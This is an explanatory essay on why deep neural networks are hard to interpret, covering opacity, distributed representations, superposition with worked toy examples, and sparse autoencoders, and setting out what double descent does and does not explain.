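# Why deep neural networks are hard to interpret, and what double descent does and does not explain

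## What it means to explain a network's output

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, adjusting them until the outputs match a large collection of examples. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can read these numbers, but even the people who built it can rarely say why it gave a particular output. Interpretability researchers try to work out why. Researchers in a related but separate field study why networks do well on inputs that were not among their examples. One of the best-known puzzles in that field is double descent, in which a model's error on new inputs falls, rises and falls again as the model grows.

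### Units, weights and training

The building block of a network is the unit, or neuron. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, describe its work in two steps. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the products, together with one further number, the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed function f that is not a straight line. The result is the unit's activation:

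activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called deep. Without the bend in f, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

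Training starts with small random weights. The developer runs examples with known answers through the network and measures the error with a loss function, which gives a single number that is large when the outputs are far from correct. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in those directions and repeats the process many times. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, points out that the examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what the layers before it should do, which is why those layers are called "hidden".

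Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list what programmers typically set in advance: the number of layers and units, the connections between them, the function f, the loss function and the learning algorithm. The structure that produces the network's output emerges during training, and people want that learned structure explained.

A network's training error is its error on the examples used to train it, and its test error is its error on examples that the developer held back. A network generalises to the extent that its test error is low. The textbook section *Generalization* describes the standard setting, which assumes that both sets of examples are drawn independently from the same source. Overfitting means matching the training examples more closely than the source they came from. Gardos (2026), a set of lecture slides also titled *Generalization*,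 gives the classic illustration with polynomial curves. As the degree of the polynomial rises, the training error falls to zero, but the test error is lowest for a cubic.

### A network that a person can explain completely

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the inputs can compute it. The output has to rise with x₂ when x₁ is 0 and fall with x₂ when x₁ is 1, but a weighted sum gives x₂ the same weight in both cases. The linear model with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input.

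Two hidden units are enough to fix this. The solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks* is:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2·h₂

There are only four possible inputs, so the whole behaviour of the network fits in a small table.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

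The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The second is active only when both are on. The output is the count, minus two when both inputs are on. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) give identical hidden activations, so from that layer onwards the network has no information about which input was on. This is harmless because exclusive-or does not depend on it.

This account makes predictions that go beyond the table. If h₂ is the correction for "both on", holding it at zero should change the output only for (1,1). When we do this, the output for (1,1) rises from 0 to 2 and the other three don't change, so the network now counts how many inputs are on. Changing an activation by hand and observing the output is called an intervention, and removing or neutralising a part in this way is called an ablation. Interventions are the nearest thing the field has to a controlled experiment, because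 they test whether an activation affects the output and not just whether the two are correlated. However, they can put a network into a state it never normally reaches. Here, the ablated network's hidden state for (1,1) is (2,0), which the intact network doesn't produce for any of the four inputs.

A large network has too many weights to work through in the same way. The exclusive-or network has nine parameters (weights and biases), two of which are zero. At one multiplication a second, a person would need almost 32 years to go once through a billion weights, and that would cover only one input. A table of every input and its output can't replace an understanding of the rule either, because there are too many inputs to list. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures.

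Following all the arithmetic in a large network would not by itself explain its output. The explanation above relied on the phrases "counts the inputs" and "both are on", which were easy to find because a person had picked tidy whole numbers for the weights. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, gradient descent would usually not arrive at weights this clean. In large networks, a single unit also often has no single role that can be described, because concepts are spread over many units. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from industry and universities, conclude that networks do not decompose naturally into neurons or layers. The exclusive-or network is most misleading as a model of other networks because it does decompose this way.

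### Three questions inside one "why"

"Why did the network produce this output?" can mean at least three different questions. The mechanism question is how the trained network computes the output from the input. The attribution question is which part of the input, which internal component or which training example is responsible for the output. The training question is why training produced this function and not another that fits the training data just as well.

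Kästner and Crook discuss an example that shows how much explanations of the same output can differ. Developers trained CLIP, an image model, to predict which text accompanied a given picture on the internet. Researchers found that sticking a written label saying "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Attributing the error to the label is easy, but that does not explain why CLIP relied on the writing when the apple was in plain view. Researchers who studied the inside of the model found part of the mechanism, neurons that respond to images and text alike, which made the error easy to predict. This still left open why training produced such neurons. A plausible guess is that words inside internet pictures often agree with the accompanying text, so reading them helps CLIP predict that text. Inspecting the neurons could not confirm this guess, because it concerns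 the data and the learning procedure.

Researchers have tended to specialise accordingly. Sharkey and colleagues separate work that asks why a model made one particular decision from work that asks how it solves a whole class of problems, and they call only the second kind mechanistic interpretability. They consider a network's decision-making understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. The exclusive-or account meets this standard, but an overlay marking the important pixels in one photograph would not, however accurate it was.

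Knowing exactly how a network computes its output is not enough to determine how much each input contributed. The mechanism of the exclusive-or network is fully known, and its output for the input (1,1) is 0. Setting either x₁ or x₂ alone to 0 raises the output to 1, but setting both to 0 leaves it unchanged. The mechanism does not determine how to divide credit between the two inputs, so any division requires an additional rule.

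The training question is also open, because a different network with the same number of units gets all four cases right too. Its hidden units are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is their sum. On the input (0.5, 0.5), which was not among the four, the original network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. If a developer trained a two-unit network on the four examples and got one of these functions, the examples alone could not explain why it was that one and not the other. The reason would have to lie in the random starting weights and the tendencies of gradient descent. A tendency to favor some equally good fits over others is called inductive bias.

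Double descent bears directly on the training question, but not on the other two. Each point on a double-descent curve is the error of a whole trained model, averaged over many test inputs, and the curve compares models of different sizes. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* therefore treats it as part of the problem of why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still generalise. *Generalization in Deep Learning* points out that practitioners typically choose among designs that can all reach zero training error, and that a more flexible design can still do better on new inputs. Zero training error is weak evidence of generalisation, since deep networks also easily fit randomly assigned labels, as *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* reports.

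A complete theory of the double-descent curve would explain how test error depends on model size, and perhaps which kinds of function training tends to produce, but not why a network mistook an apple for a phone. The theory could conceivably help indirectly, because a training procedure that favors simple functions might also produce functions with short explanations. But "simple" in theories of test error often means something like "having small weights", and small weights are no easier to interpret than large ones.

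### Opacity when nothing is secret

People mean several things when they call neural networks opaque or black boxes. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the words sometimes describe a system and sometimes the situation of the people who face it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys treated opacity as a relation between the two. Under his 2009 definition, quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The same network can therefore be more opaque to a doctor than to an engineer, and it can become less opaque to either of them as they learn more about it, even if its weights stay the same.

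Kästner and Crook, who adopt the definition, take the "relevant" elements to be robust patterns that underlie a system's behaviour and matter for what the person wants to know. On this reading, a printout of the weights does not remove opacity. Every behaviour of the network depends on the weights, but the patterns are only implicit in them, and a reader would still have to work out what they are.

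Creel attributes the opacity of large programs to their size and complexity rather than their speed. In earlier work, Humphreys had argued that computations are opaque because they run too fast for anyone to follow, and that a computation slowed down until a human could examine each step would become transparent. Creel objects that even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, which isn't a problem because people can read the records afterwards. With a large program, a person who checked every step might still not see how the steps interact to produce the result.

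The computer scientist Zachary Lipton offers a stricter test, called simulatability. A model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. The exclusive-or network passes because the calculations take less than a minute, while a network with a billion weights fails. Creel regards the time limit as an improvement but objects that a person who follows one input to one output learns little about the model as a whole. A program might have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that immediately prints an error message, even if the rest of the program is impenetrable.

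Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, any of which a system can have without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. It can reveal errors that the other two miss, such as when cosmic rays flip bits in the instruments of a balloon-borne telescope.

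Under this scheme, Creel argues, neural networks lack functional transparency. The observer knows the learning algorithm well but does not know how the learned "algorithm" arrives at its classification, or how much each neuron contributed. This is so even though one can use the weights and the input to trace every unit's response through the layers, so that, at least for smaller networks, the way the code produces the answer is in some sense known. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, have considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep. The sorting procedure discards all but 100 of some 600 million events a second, and nobody could reconstruct from such a system why it kept one event and discarded another.

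The diagnosis may be a little generous on the structural side, where Creel requires an understanding of how the parts produce the result but concedes that a map of components is of little use when they are as tiny and numerous as neurons. A deeper worry is that the scheme comes from programs people wrote, where the algorithm existed before the code. No one writes down an algorithm before training a network, and a description much shorter than the network itself may not exist.

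Publishing a model's weights removes the opacity that comes from concealment. Creel deals only with the other kind, which troubles even skilled people who have full access. Open weights put outsiders in much the same position as the developers with respect to the finished network, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind what their systems can do. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal for holding algorithms to account, says it is a mistake to equate the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works.

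Open weights are still useful because they let outsiders run experiments that might reduce opacity, such as holding h₂ at zero, which they cannot do when the network runs behind someone else's web page. Outsiders may need more than weights to answer the attribution and training questions. Without the training data and procedure, they cannot remove an example and retrain to see whether the answer changes, or restart from different random weights to see what other function training might have produced.

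## How concepts are spread across neurons

The role of each hidden unit in the exclusive-or network can be described in a phrase. The same is true of some units in large networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. But many other units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features (a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses). This makes large networks much harder to explain than if each unit had one role, such as detecting dog snouts or the colour red. In large language models, a unit with one clear meaning seems to be the exception.

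### Local and distributed codes

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart defined two ways for a network to represent entities. In a local representation, each unit stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note with the same title as the older work, compares such codes using coloured shapes, an example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making sixteen objects, and each unit is either on or off.

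| Code | Units needed | Units on for a red circle | What one unit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per object | 16 | 1 | One object, such as "red circle" |
| One unit per colour and one per shape | 8 | 2 | A colour or a shape |
| Objects numbered in arbitrary order, with the number in binary | 4 | Between 0 and 4 | Eight objects with nothing particular in common |

The sixteen-unit code uses many units, but it can represent any collection of objects at once. A unit in the next layer can also use a weighted sum to pick out any subset, such as black circles and white triangles but not white circles or black triangles. No weighted sum of the eight-unit code can pick out that subset, because this is the exclusive-or problem again. The eight-unit code also fails when two objects are present, because a red circle with a blue square turns on the same four units as a blue circle with a red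 square. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem, since the code does not specify which colour goes with which shape. The binary code uses the fewest units, but the next layer generally can't even pick out "red" with a weighted sum.

A big advantage of distributed codes is that what a network learns about one thing can carry over to similar things. Hinton and colleagues describe a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, changing the weights attached to the chimpanzee pattern also makes the network more likely to output that gorillas like onions. If each animal had its own unit, nothing about gorillas would change. When the facts are unrelated, the same overlap causes harmful changes, which Hinton and colleagues call interference.

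Distributed codes can also be more precise. Suppose a network has to record the position of a dot, and each unit is on when the dot falls inside that unit's zone. With small zones that don't overlap, precision grows only with the kth root of the number of units, where k is the number of dimensions of the space. With large overlapping circular zones, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and there are many more edges to cross. Hinton and colleagues show that precision is then proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, for n units with zones of radius r. For something with six dimensions, like the position, orientation and endpoint of an edge in space, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as precise, even though each active unit on its own then gives less information about the edge.

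This works only if few dots are present at once. When many dots crowd together, each zone contains several, and different arrangements produce the same pattern. Hinton and colleagues therefore concluded that such codes need features that are sparse, meaning rarely present. The same condition is central to the modern theory of superposition.

### The objection from sentence structure

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used a version of the binding problem to argue against connectionism, the view that the mind works like a network of simple units. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" with three active features, "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". To represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", it turns on those three plus "Bill as agent", "hates" and "Sally as patient". It would turn on the same six features for "John loves Sally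 and Bill hates Mary", so its representation doesn't distinguish the two sentences.

One repair is to use more specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences, and still could not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from the reverse. Another repair is to give the features a grammar, so that they combine as words do. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this would work, but argue that the network would then be only the hardware on which an ordinary symbol-processing system runs.

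Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, replied that patterns of activity can represent grammatical structure without a separate unit for each symbol. In his method, each name and each role, such as "the one loved in the first clause", has a list of numbers. For each name and the role it fills, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, then adds up the results across all the pairs. Swapping Mary and Sally changes the total, and the scheme needs only a stock of names and roles, not a feature for every sentence. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) describes these patterns as vectors that encode the tree diagrams of classical theories, but denies that they solve the problem.

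The example about Mary and Sally matters for explaining a network's output, whether or not the mind is connectionist. Even a complete list of the features active on a sentence could leave out who loves whom. If a language model gets this right, the information must be somewhere in its activations, but someone who reads only the list will miss it.

### Features as directions

If a layer has d units, its activations on a given input form a list of d numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a d-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in this space and the activations are a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

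activations = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here x₁ is the strength of the first feature and W₁ is its direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks widely represent features this way. It combines the claim that activations break up into features that one can understand separately with the claim that each feature corresponds to a direction. Its best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside language models. Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender.

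Under the hypothesis, a feature can be complex and still correspond to a single direction. A network might need many layers to work out that a sentence is sarcastic, but could then represent "sarcastic" as one direction in the last of those layers. Elhage and colleagues expect such directions because a unit in the next layer can read them in one step. The unit's weighted sum is large when the activations point along its weights and zero when they are perpendicular. Reading a feature stored another way would take additional layers.

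The hypothesis relies on the term "feature", which nobody has satisfactorily defined. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car", while counting only properties that humans understand would exclude anything a network has discovered that people don't yet have a concept for. Elhage and colleagues settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, which they admit is slightly circular. This definition is also hard to apply because such a network usually doesn't exist.

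Suppose that features are directions. It does not follow that single units mean anything. Take a tiny embedding with two units, one for "royal" and one for "female". "King" is (1, 0), "woman" is (0, 1) and "queen" is (1, 1). Now replace the two units with two others:

u = 0.71 × (royal + female)

v = 0.71 × (royal − female)

"King" becomes (0.71, 0.71), "woman" becomes (0.71, −0.71) and "queen" becomes (1.41, 0). Neither new unit represents "royal" or "female", but no information is lost, because 0.71 × (u + v) gives back "royal" and 0.71 × (u − v) gives back "female". If the developer changes the next layer's weights to match, the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input. In general, one can change the basis by multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹, without affecting the output. Someone who inspected the units one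 at a time would find the first network easy to understand and the second confusing, though the two compute the same function.

The trick fails if the layer applies a function such as ReLU to each unit separately. ReLU would turn the −0.71 for "woman" into 0, and the next layer would then compute a value of 0.5 for "royal" instead of 0. Because the function acts on individual units, Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. They expect this to encourage features to line up with units, but not to guarantee it. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, the multilayer perceptrons have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, the channel through which the layers pass information to each other, does not.

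The two-unit embedding also shows why it helps to distinguish polysemanticity, distributed codes and superposition. After the change of basis, both units are polysemantic, since each responds to royalty and to gender. The code is distributed, since each feature involves both units. But there is no superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions, because the embedding has two features and two dimensions. The feature directions are perpendicular, so the next layer can read either feature without error. A researcher could find a rotation that gives each feature its own unit, which is impossible with superposition because there are more features than units.

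### More features than dimensions

At first sight superposition looks impossible, since a space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. Olah explains informally why sparse features change this. Four on/off units have sixteen patterns. Four features that can occur in any combination use up all sixteen, so there is no space left for a fifth. If the features never occur together, though, the same sixteen patterns can stand for sixteen different things. Most real cases fall in between. A hundred features that can occur in any combination need 2¹⁰⁰ patterns and therefore a hundred units. If at most two are ever present at the same time, there are only 5,051 combinations, and thirteen units have enough patterns for all of them. (This counts patterns only. A decoder that could read such a code might have to be very complicated.)

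Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would find codes of this sort. They built a small network that squeezes a list of n features, x, into a smaller number of hidden units, h, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The network uses the same directions to write features into the hidden layer and to read them out. In the artificial data, each feature was absent with probability S and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error of the reconstruction, with greater weight on some features to represent their importance.

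With five features and two hidden units, the number of features the network represented depended on how rare they were. When all the features were always present, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had hidden units, however rare the features were.

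The simplest case, with two features and one hidden unit, shows what the ReLU contributes. The first feature pushes the hidden unit up and the second pushes it down, so h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, the first output is exactly right, and the ReLU turns the second, which would have been negative, into zero. If only the second feature is present, the outputs swap roles. The network makes errors only when both features are present, because they cancel each other.

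The alternative is to keep one feature and always output the average value of the other. If the two features are equally important and each is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected error is p²/3 for sharing the unit and p/3 − p²/4 for dropping a feature. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 1%, dropping a feature produces about a hundred times as much error as sharing. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison while also varying the importance of the second feature, and found that the best arrangement changes abruptly, like a phase change in physics.

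How a network arranges features also depends on which ones tend to occur together. In the same experiments, networks gave perpendicular directions to features that always appeared together and opposite directions to features that never did. This makes sense if interference hurts performance only when both features are present. The unrelated concepts that share a unit in a real network may therefore be ones that rarely occur together, rather than a random collection.

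### The pentagon, worked through

Up to four directions can fit in two dimensions with every pair at least 90 degrees apart. All the interference is then zero or negative, and the ReLU removes it. A fifth direction makes some positive interference unavoidable, and the network needs a negative bias to cancel it.

Five features can be represented by directions at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, each with squared length L. When feature 1 is present with strength 1, the weighted sum is L for its own output and L·cos 72°, or 0.309L, for each of its neighbours. With a bias of b, exact reconstruction requires L + b = 1 and 0.309L + b = 0, which gives L = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The other two features, each 144 degrees from feature 1, have negative sums, so the ReLU sets their outputs to zero.

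| Features present, each with strength 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72 degrees apart) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144 degrees apart) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are present, the network identifies them correctly but overstates their strengths. It makes a much worse mistake when features 1 and 3 are present, because both vanish from the output and feature 2, which is absent, appears with strength 0.447. Features 1 and 3 together produce the same hidden activations as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618, so no decoder that reads only the hidden layer can distinguish the two cases.

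Such collisions are rare if the features are rare and independent. If each of the five features is present on 1% of inputs, two or more are present together on 0.098% of inputs. The bad case, in which exactly two features are present and they are 144 degrees apart, happens on about 0.049% of inputs, because half of the ten possible pairs are that far apart. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, two or more are present together on 8.1%, and at 50% this rises to 81%. This is why the network in the experiment stopped using the pentagon when features became common.

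The chosen values of L and b are exact only for features of strength 1. The bias subtracts 0.447 from every output, so a single feature of strength 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and any feature weaker than 0.31 comes out as 0. Feature strengths varied in the actual experiment, so the trained values were a compromise, and Elhage and colleagues describe the resulting bias as slight. Gradient descent also often found a worse arrangement, so to get clean pentagons they trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

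### Why high-dimensional spaces have room

Interference in the pentagon is large because neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart. In spaces with many dimensions, most pairs of directions are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular, and for two random directions in d dimensions its magnitude is typically about 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions this is 0.01, which puts the angle within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle.

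The cosine is a sum of many small positive and negative products, which mostly cancel, so a large value is unlikely. The chance that it exceeds some tolerance ε in either direction is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A collection of N directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so one can choose up to about exp(dε²/4) directions while keeping every pair within the tolerance. With 10,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 72 billion directions, all between 84 and 96 degrees apart. With 1,000 dimensions and the same tolerance, the formula guarantees only 12, far fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular directions already available. The guaranteed number grows exponentially with d, but it becomes useful only when d is large compared with 1/ε².

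Small errors can still add up. Suppose a layer with 10,000 dimensions represents 100,000 features in random directions, and each feature is present 1% of the time with strength 1. About 1,000 features are then present on every input, so collisions, which were rare in the pentagon, are constant. When the network reads out one feature, each of the others present adds an error of about 0.01 with a random sign, and the total error is typically about 0.32. If each feature is present only 0.1% of the time, the total falls to about 0.1. The error in a large network therefore depends on the number of features present at once compared with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as a chain of inequalities, in which there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns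 of active features.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a second condition, that the network can tolerate some interference. It doesn't have to recover every feature exactly, as long as the errors don't harm its performance on the task. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that this arrangement lets a model represent more concepts with limited computing power, so training might well favour it.

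### How strong the evidence is in real language models

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn superposition, but not that large language models do, and they say it is very unclear which of their results carry over. Their experimental conditions were also favourable, since they chose the features, made them sparse and independent, and trained the network to reconstruct all of them. A language model is trained to predict text instead, and nobody has a list of its features.

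The most direct evidence for superposition is that polysemantic units are common. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and it warns against assuming that training has gone wrong. Superposition would explain such units, but so would other causes. The change of basis produces them without any shortage of dimensions, though only in layers without a privileged basis. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity. Adding units to a layer should ease a shortage of dimensions, but it might not end sharing that arises by accident.

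A second argument, made in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, uses the pigeonhole principle. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. This is true, but it doesn't establish that a given model has more features than neurons. The number of things a model can talk about is a poor guide to how many features it has, because it can represent many things by combining a few features. The eight-unit code for coloured shapes represented sixteen objects with eight features and no superposition, by combining colours with shapes. A language model might likewise represent "Italian physicist" by combining "Italian" with "physicist". Still, many useful features don't seem to break up in this way. Elhage and colleagues give the example of references to a specific famous person, and a model may encounter many such people.

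Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports that they have successfully broken up the activations of language models, but notes that this work assumes there are more features than dimensions. An autoencoder set up to return more directions than dimensions will do so whether or not the model uses them all, so the size of its dictionary is not an independent count of the model's features.

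Unlike the rival explanations, superposition predicts a mixture of units with one clear meaning and units without. In the toy networks, the less important features went into superposition first, and the most important ones kept perpendicular directions until the features became quite sparse. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* cites a similar theoretical result by Scherlis and colleagues, that the best use of limited capacity tends to make the less important features share it. This would fit the finding that some units in image models have a single clear meaning while many others do not.

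*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may require cleaner directions. This is plausible for frequent features, but for safety-critical ones it seems too optimistic if taken as a prediction. In the toy model, a feature is "important" if errors on it raise the training loss. A feature can matter a great deal to a model's users and still be so rare in the training text that errors on it barely raise the loss. The theory implies that such a feature is a natural candidate for superposition.

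Large language models probably use superposition to some extent, because the conditions for it are mild and small networks learned it easily in training. It is much less certain how much of the disorder inside a real model superposition explains. It probably affects computation as well as storage, since Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to calculate absolute values with features in superposition.

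### Circles and curved surfaces

The discussion so far has assumed that each feature is a single direction, and that only how far the activations extend along it varies. This suits a feature like "royal", which is present to some degree, but it suits the days of the week less well. If a network placed the days along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two would be at opposite ends even though Monday follows Sunday. If it gave them seven perpendicular directions, every pair of days would be equally far apart, and the order would be lost.

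A circle solves both problems. The seven days sit at equal intervals of about 51 degrees, and each day corresponds to a pair of numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. Neighbouring days are close together, including Sunday and Monday, and "three days later" is a rotation of about 154 degrees from any starting point. A curved surface could represent other quantities in the same way, with two or more numbers fixing the position on it.

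*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) disputes that single directions are enough to represent every feature. It noted that comparatively little research had been done on non-linear features. One of the few exceptions it cites is a proof that a one-layer transformer, with its usual order of operations swapped, can learn from examples in its input to apply a non-linear function and then fit a linear rule to the results. This implies that the features in between need not be linear in the original input.

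Circular features are difficult to tell apart from superposition, because seven points on a circle look much like a larger version of the pentagon. The days of the week rarely need to be active together, so they are good candidates for sharing two dimensions. The same activations can therefore be described as seven one-dimensional features in superposition or as one two-dimensional feature. Both descriptions predict a ring of points, so a plot of the ring can't distinguish them, but they differ in what they predict for the points in between. Olah notes that codes with maximal superposition generally can't represent things between their features, so a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean nothing in particular, or perhaps a weak mixture of the two. On a true circle, it might mean Monday night. A researcher could also rotate the activations by a seventh of a circle, about 51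 degrees, and see whether the model's answers to questions about dates all move forward by a day.

Defenders of the linear hypothesis can reply, as Elhage and colleagues remark, that even non-linear representations can be seen as linear ones with more exotic features. A circle is the sum of a cosine feature along one direction and a sine feature along another, and both are linear. This preserves the hypothesis but makes it much less useful. No one has a concept of the cosine of the day of the week, and its value means nothing to a person without the sine. The starting point on the circle is also arbitrary, so rotating the circle would give a different pair of features that worked equally well. A method that assumes every feature is a direction with its own meaning could split such a circle into two meaningless components, or into seven separate days with no trace of their order.

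## Whether the hidden features can be recovered

If a layer holds its features in superposition, researchers can't find them by looking at its units one at a time, but they might still be able to recover the features' directions from the activations. The main tool they have tried is the sparse autoencoder. They have found many directions with readable meanings this way, but it is less clear how many of these are features the original network uses, or whether the method works better than methods that need less compute.

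A more direct solution would be to train networks that have no superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this by allowing very few units to be active at once, but units still came out polysemantic. An example with one on/off unit and four equally likely features shows why. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different word. If the unit responds to one feature, the network predicts perfectly when that feature is present and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic unit. Bricken and colleagues gave up on this approach for language models and instead tried to recover the features after training.

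### From activations to a dictionary

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the finished model and records the activations of one layer. Call one such list of numbers x. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list, with one number for each entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the activations, cᵢ is a bias and fᵢ is the strength of entry i. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

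x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The directions d₁ to d_F are the dictionary. Gradient descent adjusts all these weights, biases and directions to make a loss as small as possible on average. In the version used by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the loss is:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for every entry in use, and λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction because the autoencoder could otherwise halve a strength and double the length of its direction, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

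The pentagon from the toy experiments shows why the penalty matters. Suppose only feature 1 is present, and the activations are a step of length 1 in its direction. A dictionary of the five directions can rebuild this exactly with either feature 1 at strength 1 or the two neighbouring directions at strength 1.618 each, because the neighbours' sideways parts cancel. The reconstruction loss is zero both ways, but the penalty is λ for the single feature and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature. But the penalty cannot undo collisions. Features 1 and 3 together still produce the same activations as feature 2 alone, and the encoder will pick out feature 2.

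The penalty also makes every strength come out too low, and weak features vanish. If a feature is present on its own with strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, which would take 2.5 off the strength of a lone feature. On their scale, the activations of a layer with 10,000 dimensions have a typical length of 100. Later designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths, or by setting those below a threshold to zero and leaving the rest unchanged.

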